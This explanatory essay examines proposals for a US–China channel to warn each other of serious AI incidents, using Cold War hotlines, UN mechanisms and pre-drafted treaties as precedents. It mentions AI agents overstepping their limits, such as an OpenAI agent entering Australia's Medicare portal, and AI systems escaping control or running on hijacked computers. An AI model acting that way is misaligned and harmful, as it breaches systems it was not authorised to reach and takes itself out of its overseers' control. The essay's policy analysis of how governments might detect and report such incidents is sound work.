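According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A military channel might be the better route for warnings about an accident with an AI weapon, because officers would probably hear about it before any civilian regulator.

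The American side was cautious about going further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

### What happened in November

Bessent described the channel more fully on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's September text had mentioned neither subject.

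Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

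The leaders' meeting doesn't seem to have settled how the channel would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation are still unclear. That wording is weaker than September's promise to set one up, but it is the newspaper's and not official. It is also unclear whether the meeting counted as the November exchange that both governments had promised.

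The next day, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described this understanding as covering first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first rule but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments released no written statement of the understanding after the talks. Outsiders therefore cannot check which version Xi accepted.

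### What the governments still had to settle

Experts disagree about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

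These thresholds are far apart. If the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese portal instead, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably wouldn't have, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that the leaders themselves should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

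Triolo expected the channel to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The governments haven't said who those staff would be. Bessent negotiated the channel for the United States, but his department doesn't test AI models.

They would also have to decide how much to disclose. Chan suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect what they shared.

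How well a government can verify a warning depends on what the warning claims. If American AI agents were inside a Chinese network, the United States could list the internet addresses they used and the traces they left, and Chinese engineers could search their own logs for these. The engineers could do this without trusting the United States or being told about the model. But they couldn't check in this way whether the intrusion was an accident, or whether a model that had not yet left its developer was as dangerous as the Americans claimed. The two governments could therefore start with warnings about intrusions, where the recipient could soon confirm an honest warning, and build a record of accurate warnings before exchanging claims that are harder to test.

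### Reporting duties at home

Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and only then a shared threshold for telling each other about those incidents. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases support his argument, because in both the developer took days or weeks to find out what its agents had done.

Under California's law, reports go to state officials, mostly after someone has been hurt. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules should cover an AI agent breaking into an operator's systems, but they may not cover a developer losing control of a model without any sign of an attack.

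Waiting for complete reporting laws would nevertheless be a mistake. Officials sometimes learn of an incident from the victim or an intelligence service. They could also use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings. "Is this yours?" might be the most useful message in the first hour, when neither government knows what has happened.

Other experts expect little from the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

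The vague outcome in Shenzhen fits these predictions, but neither expert called the talks useless, and McGuire thought they could help build confidence. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular low-level contact would also show whether the two sides could understand each other's technical terms.

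### The hotline between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June and opened it in August 1963. It carried typed text instead of speech because written messages are less likely to be misunderstood and give leaders time to think before they answer. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock to detect faults at once.

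The leaders first used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. A warning about an escaped AI system would have much the same purpose, but Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, whereas a government may not know what an AI agent will do next.

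Leaders also used the line during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war in the Middle East. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly called false.

Sometimes the other government doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, although a telephone link had connected the two defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials may see little reason to reassure an adversary during a crisis, when its uncertainty gives them some leverage.

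Two later agreements are closer to what a channel for AI warnings needs. In 1971, eight years after they set up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on which incidents required a warning. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three ways to communicate about dangerous events in computer networks. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical details, centres that already handled nuclear notifications would carry formal messages, and senior officials would have a telephone line. This lets engineers handle routine problems without involving a president. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through the nuclear centres warning Russia against interfering in the American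 election. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and others had published them, so the warning came too late to prevent that part of the interference.

### Taking a warning to the Security Council

A bilateral channel leaves out every other country that an escaped AI system might harm. The UN Security Council can hear a warning on behalf of them all. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on AI's risks on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported.

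The Council may invite anyone it considers able to supply useful information, so a developer could in principle warn all 15 members about a particular model at once. But the developer would need an invitation and could choose what to disclose, and a briefing doesn't oblige anyone to act. A public meeting would also be a poor place to describe an unrepaired flaw.

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can, without an invitation, bring to the UN Security Council any matter they think may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres invoked this power over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for a ceasefire resolution, Britain abstained, and the United States vetoed it.

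An alarm about AI could meet the same obstacle. The Security Council's five permanent members can't veto a decision to discuss something, which needs nine votes from any members. Neither the United States nor China could therefore stop the Council alone from discussing an American or Chinese model, but either could veto an order to shut one down. The Council also received the nuclear agency's reports on North Korea promptly, but took years to impose sanctions. Since 2022, a veto has automatically led to a General Assembly debate within ten working days. The debate puts some public pressure on the country that cast the veto, but the process is too slow for an escaped AI system.

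The Secretary-General would also need reliable information, and the UN's AI Panel is not well placed to provide it quickly. The Panel reviews existing research on civilian uses of AI, while a matter for the Security Council is likely to be partly military or secret. The Panel's co-chairs could still warn the Secretary-General informally of a danger, but they shouldn't rely on knowing Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026.

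The Panel could do more before and after a crisis. Beforehand, it could write a brief comparing possible definitions of a serious incident. This would give American and Chinese negotiators a starting point that neither government had written, and the Panel has two members from each country. Chatham House suggests the Panel as one possible host for an audit, after a crisis, of which preventive measures had worked. The US government's hostility to the Panel would limit its influence in both roles, though American officials could use its definition without crediting it.

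### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments that wait for an emergency to negotiate will have to settle basic questions when they have the least time. Chatham House therefore recommends drafting agreements in advance. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the ozone treaty. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they strongly warm the climate. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed limits in 2010, and the text was ready when political support arrived. Informal discussions also let countries try out ideas without taking an official position.

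Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft. Governments must have agreed on its scope and main obligations, be able to adapt it to the crisis that occurs, and already have the means to monitor and enforce it. International organisations could also prepare their own procedures to use without waiting for a treaty.

The Kigali Amendment is a weak example of preparing for an emergency, because no sudden crisis led to its adoption. Governments spent years persuading one another, and an important step came in 2013, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on HFCs. The amendment is better evidence that the United States and China can persuade other countries to join them once the two agree.

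The nuclear notification convention supports the argument better. Its drafters saved time after Chernobyl by working from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985. But the Soviet government had not given a warning despite those guidelines. Chatham House acknowledges that governments might not use a draft in a crisis, since that depends on political will at the time.

Critics can also object that the draft may not fit the actual crisis. Britain had a detailed plan for pandemic influenza, and the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI agreement about stolen weights might be little help if thousands of agents were already running on hijacked computers. A definition based on the computation used in training could be out of date within a year or two.

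Chatham House would deal with this by making drafts modular, so that governments could choose the parts that applied. It also suggests leaving difficult questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve the final text. That makes the draft easier to write, but it postpones arguments over those questions until the emergency, when a disagreement would do the most damage.

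The safest parts to draft first are those that governments would need in any AI crisis. The United States and China could agree on who receives a message, how soon the recipient must acknowledge it, how they will protect its contents, and when the next update is due. On a standard form, the sender could report what happened, whether it was continuing, what the recipient should look for in its own networks, and what the sender didn't yet know. None of this requires the two countries to predict the crisis or agree on how dangerous AI is, and their officials could test the procedure with an invented incident before they had to report a real one.
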